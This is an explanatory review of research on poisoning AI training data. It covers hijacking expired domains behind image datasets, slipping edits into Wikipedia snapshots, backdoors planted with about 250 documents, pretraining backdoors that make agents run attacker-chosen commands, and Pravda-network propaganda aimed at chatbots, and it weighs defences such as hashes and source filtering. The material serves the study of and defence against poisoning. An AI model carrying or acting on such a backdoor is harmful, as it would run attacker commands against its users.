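| Where did it come from? | camera 7 | a web address |
| Who worked on it? | store-ops, annotator 12 | usually unknown |
| What does the date mean? | when the camera recorded it | when the crawler fetched it |
| Has it changed since? | compare with the signed hash | perhaps compare with an unsigned hash |

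Records are often poor even for deliberately assembled datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites, the licence was missing for more than 70% of datasets and error rates exceeded 50%. The audit didn't look for poison, but a licence is one of the easier facts to record about a dataset, and a developer who can't find it is unlikely to find out who wrote each example.

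### The same address with different content

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit this delay. Owners only lease their domain names (the part of an address that identifies a website), and when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the name and put different images at the old addresses.

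The exposure in some of the datasets they examined was as follows. The last column is a minimum.

| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | On domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
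| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

These shares are small, but an attacker needs only a small amount of poison. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify the chosen picture 60% of the time. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

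They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. People were still downloading even the older datasets, and the logs showed more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. A search for signs of past attacks on two of the datasets found none.

A provenance record doesn't reveal that a web address has a new owner, because the address in the record is still correct.

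Snapshots of editable sites can also be poisoned. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but many training sets use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a page is copied between a bad edit and its correction, that copy keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get them into the saved copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocking of abusive users would probably keep a real attack well below these figures.

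Wikipedia could reduce this weakness fairly easily by holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### What a hash check throws away

The maintainer of a list of image addresses can protect users by publishing a hash of each image along with its address. The user's software then discards any download whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain.

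The cost is that websites change their images for harmless reasons, such as resizing them or saving them in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018:

| Images | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

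A user who enforced the check in 2023 would therefore have rejected 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still available, though the search for past attacks suggests that hardly any of the changes were malicious. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

After the warning, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Hashes help only if downloaders check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper first came out had no hashes.

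Hashes help even less with Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. A news site's front page, for example, is supposed to change every day. A hash of the archive's copy can show only that nobody has altered it since the crawl. Carlini and colleagues have no general solution and call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

### How few documents a backdoor needs

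Before October 2025, researchers generally described poison in language-model training data as a percentage, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, this implied that an attacker would need far more poisoned documents to affect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

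The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions to plant a simple backdoor, which would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

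The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
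| Standard training set | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Tokens in the 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Share of the training set | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. One used a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, and another poisoned the fine-tuning data of two chat models. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

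People often quote the result without its limits. Models learn to produce gibberish more easily than most behaviors an attacker might want, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The pretrained models did not go through post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so post-training might do the same. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a crawler and several filters.

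### Two follow-ups from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose.

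The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored within a point of unpoisoned ones on ordinary benchmarks, so an accuracy test would have missed the backdoor, as with the yellow umbrella.

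However, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested rates as low as 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's total. At that rate, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. This is evidence that a small amount of poison can survive post-training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents reliably plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished product. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both.

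Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the step the 2025 study had skipped, which is getting poison into the training set. They considered comments that an attacker leaves on ordinary websites. For ethical reasons they posted nothing on real sites, and instead simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl:

| Stage | Share that passes |
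| --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get comments onto 250 pages in the final training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may be too low, because they counted every page with a comment section and some of those sites block automated posts. It also depends on the filters used for one open dataset, Dolma 3.

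Their comparison with the 250-document result is also loose because the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Comments on 250 pages would total about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens used in the earlier attack.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival. Models of every size picked up the bias, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from the larger ones. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 1.3 billion. This is the opposite of the trend for agents. The two studies differ in model size, the kind of poison and the training that followed, so neither is enough to establish how poison behaves in the largest models.

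### Removing one website at a time

The web has too many domains for IBM's filter to treat each one as a source, because the filter trains one model with each source's data and one without. The images in LAION-400M came from 5.6 million domains. One of the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours on four servers. Repeating that run once for each domain would take the same servers about 5,700 years.

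One training run per domain wouldn't be enough anyway, because results vary by chance from run to run. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples from a small language model's training set, repeating every comparison 50 times.

Suppose the company could afford all this and also knew the trigger, so that it could test for the backdoor directly. The outcome would then depend on how the attacker had distributed the 250 documents:

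| Where the documents are | Left after removing one poisoned domain | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on one domain | 0 | backdoor disappears |
| 125 on each of two domains | 125 | uncertain, since 100 failed and 250 worked |
| One on each of 250 domains | 249 | backdoor stays |

In the last case, the filter would let all 250 domains through, one after another, as with the mislabelled cars. The company would have to remove many of the poisoned domains at once, without knowing which they were.

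It might find them by grouping on something other than the domain. If one person left all the comments, grouping by author would put them in one segment, but a crawl doesn't record who wrote them. A domain can also be too large a unit. Leaving out Wikipedia because of a few poisoned articles would discard the work of all its honest editors, and the same is true of any site where many people publish.

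### Smaller models as stand-ins

One way to reduce the computation is to run the comparison on a small model, called a proxy, and assume that the large one would respond similarly. Training a model with 600 million parameters on its standard amount of text takes about 470 times less computation than training one with 13 billion, if computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

Studies of ordinary data give this approach some support. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxies with an architecture similar to the target model's remained useful for estimating which data had influenced it, even when they differed from it in size. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, reports that estimates from small and large models can correlate strongly, but warns that the method's accuracy depends on the strength of that correlation.

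It is less clear that a proxy would reveal poison. The 250-document study is encouraging, because the same number of documents affected both small and large models, so a backdoor in the large model should also have appeared in the proxy. The results for agents are less encouraging, because a company that tested only the smallest model would have seen the backdoor on 13.1% of prompts and might have underestimated the threat to the largest, where the rate was 92.7%.

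*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) points out that a proxy also has to be retrained for each source. The paper tries influence functions too, which need no retraining. In several subject areas, the influence estimates tended to rank the sources in the opposite order from their measured benefit. The paper suggests that this may be because the tests were very small.

The method also checks at most five documents per source to save computation. That may be enough to judge a website's general quality, but if one of a site's 10,000 pages is poisoned, a random sample of five has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it.

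### Lists of trusted sites and limits per site

Instead of testing sources, a developer could accept only websites on a list of trusted ones. This would exclude most of the sites an attacker could set up or take over, but it would also exclude a great deal of ordinary text. Trusted sites can carry poison too, including Wikipedia, which would be on almost any such list.

Graf and colleagues suggest less drastic measures. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or remove comments before training. They could also compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. The study did not test any of these measures against poisoning. Comparing crawls might produce many false alarms if developers flagged every change to a page, since 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving images in Conceptual Captions had changed within five years.

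Developers could also limit how many documents they accept from each domain. With a limit of 100, no single domain could supply the 250 documents that the simple backdoor needed, but an attacker with three domains could, and the limit would discard nearly all of Wikipedia. A limit of one document per domain would force the attacker to use 250 domains, but it would also discard almost the entire crawl.

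The closest thing to a working version is *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the zero-knowledge proposal whose declared policy can limit how often a model sees certain kinds of data. Akgül and colleagues report no violations of these limits in their tests. This is evidence that a limit can be enforced during fine-tuning, but it does not show that any particular limit stops poisoning.

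Some researchers think the threat is overstated. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that developers clean web text thoroughly and tightly control later training data, so attackers have less access than most poisoning papers assume. The simulated comments partly support this, since the filters rejected about 94% of the pages that carried them. But the filters screened for page quality, and they passed 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

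Filters that look for poison directly have also done badly in recent tests on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poison can survive defences applied to the data. Those it studies include having another model rewrite every answer. Inspecting the text therefore can't reliably replace knowing where it came from.

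### The Pravda network in live search

Filtering by source should work best when the suspect material comes from known websites. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, believe the network's main audience is AI systems and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

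A chatbot can pick up such material from its model's training data or from a web search while answering. Reports on the network often confuse the two, although blocking the sites after training prevents only the second.

The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. Many headlines, including the Alliance's, presented this as a problem with training data. But in the passage that Meduza (2025) quotes, NewsGuard referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the claims came from live search.

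Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used it to support the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

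Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions on subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce, rather than to successful grooming. But the two explanations could both be true, since someone who wants to influence chatbots would do well to publish on exactly those topics. The study is small, and because the chatbots could search the web, it can't show what the models had learned in training.

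### The Pravda network in training data

The main evidence on training data is DFRLab's 2026 audit of Common Crawl. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all of them had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up about 0.002% of it.

This is 160 times the number of documents in the 2025 backdoor study, but the comparison means little because those documents all taught the model the same response to one trigger, while the Pravda pages are ordinary articles on many subjects. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as evidence that propaganda can compromise a model's answers, a claim that goes beyond what the experiments tested.

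Being in the archive also doesn't mean that a model learned from the pages. DFRLab looked for memorised text by giving a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the researchers tried other sources:

| Source | Found in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
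| --- | --- | --- |
| An article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | at least 17 copies in 2023 | almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence campaign | nearly 10,000 pages | no |
| Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation | empty pages without the article text | no |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because the sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The RT result shows that state propaganda has entered at least one model's training data. But nobody in this audit could test a model trained after the Pravda network's articles appeared, so DFRLab's broader statement that training data "has already been compromised" is too strong for that network.

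A developer can easily exclude the network because outside researchers maintain a public database of its sites. Removing every page from those domains takes one pass through the crawl and no retraining. This works because people have already identified the sites by reading what they publish, and the developer can match each page to a known site by its web address.

The address is less useful for filtering out copied claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in Community Notes, the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. If an editor has repeated a claim on Wikipedia and cited a Pravda site for it, blocking the Pravda domains leaves the Wikipedia article in the training set. A developer could trace forward from the blocked sites by searching the remaining pages for links to them,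 but would miss any page that repeats the claim without a link.

Copies also undermine Carlini and colleagues' suggested defence for web data in general, which is to trust only material that appears on many different websites. The Pravda network publishes the same stories on dozens of sites that look independent, so a filter that counted domains would treat those stories as widely confirmed.
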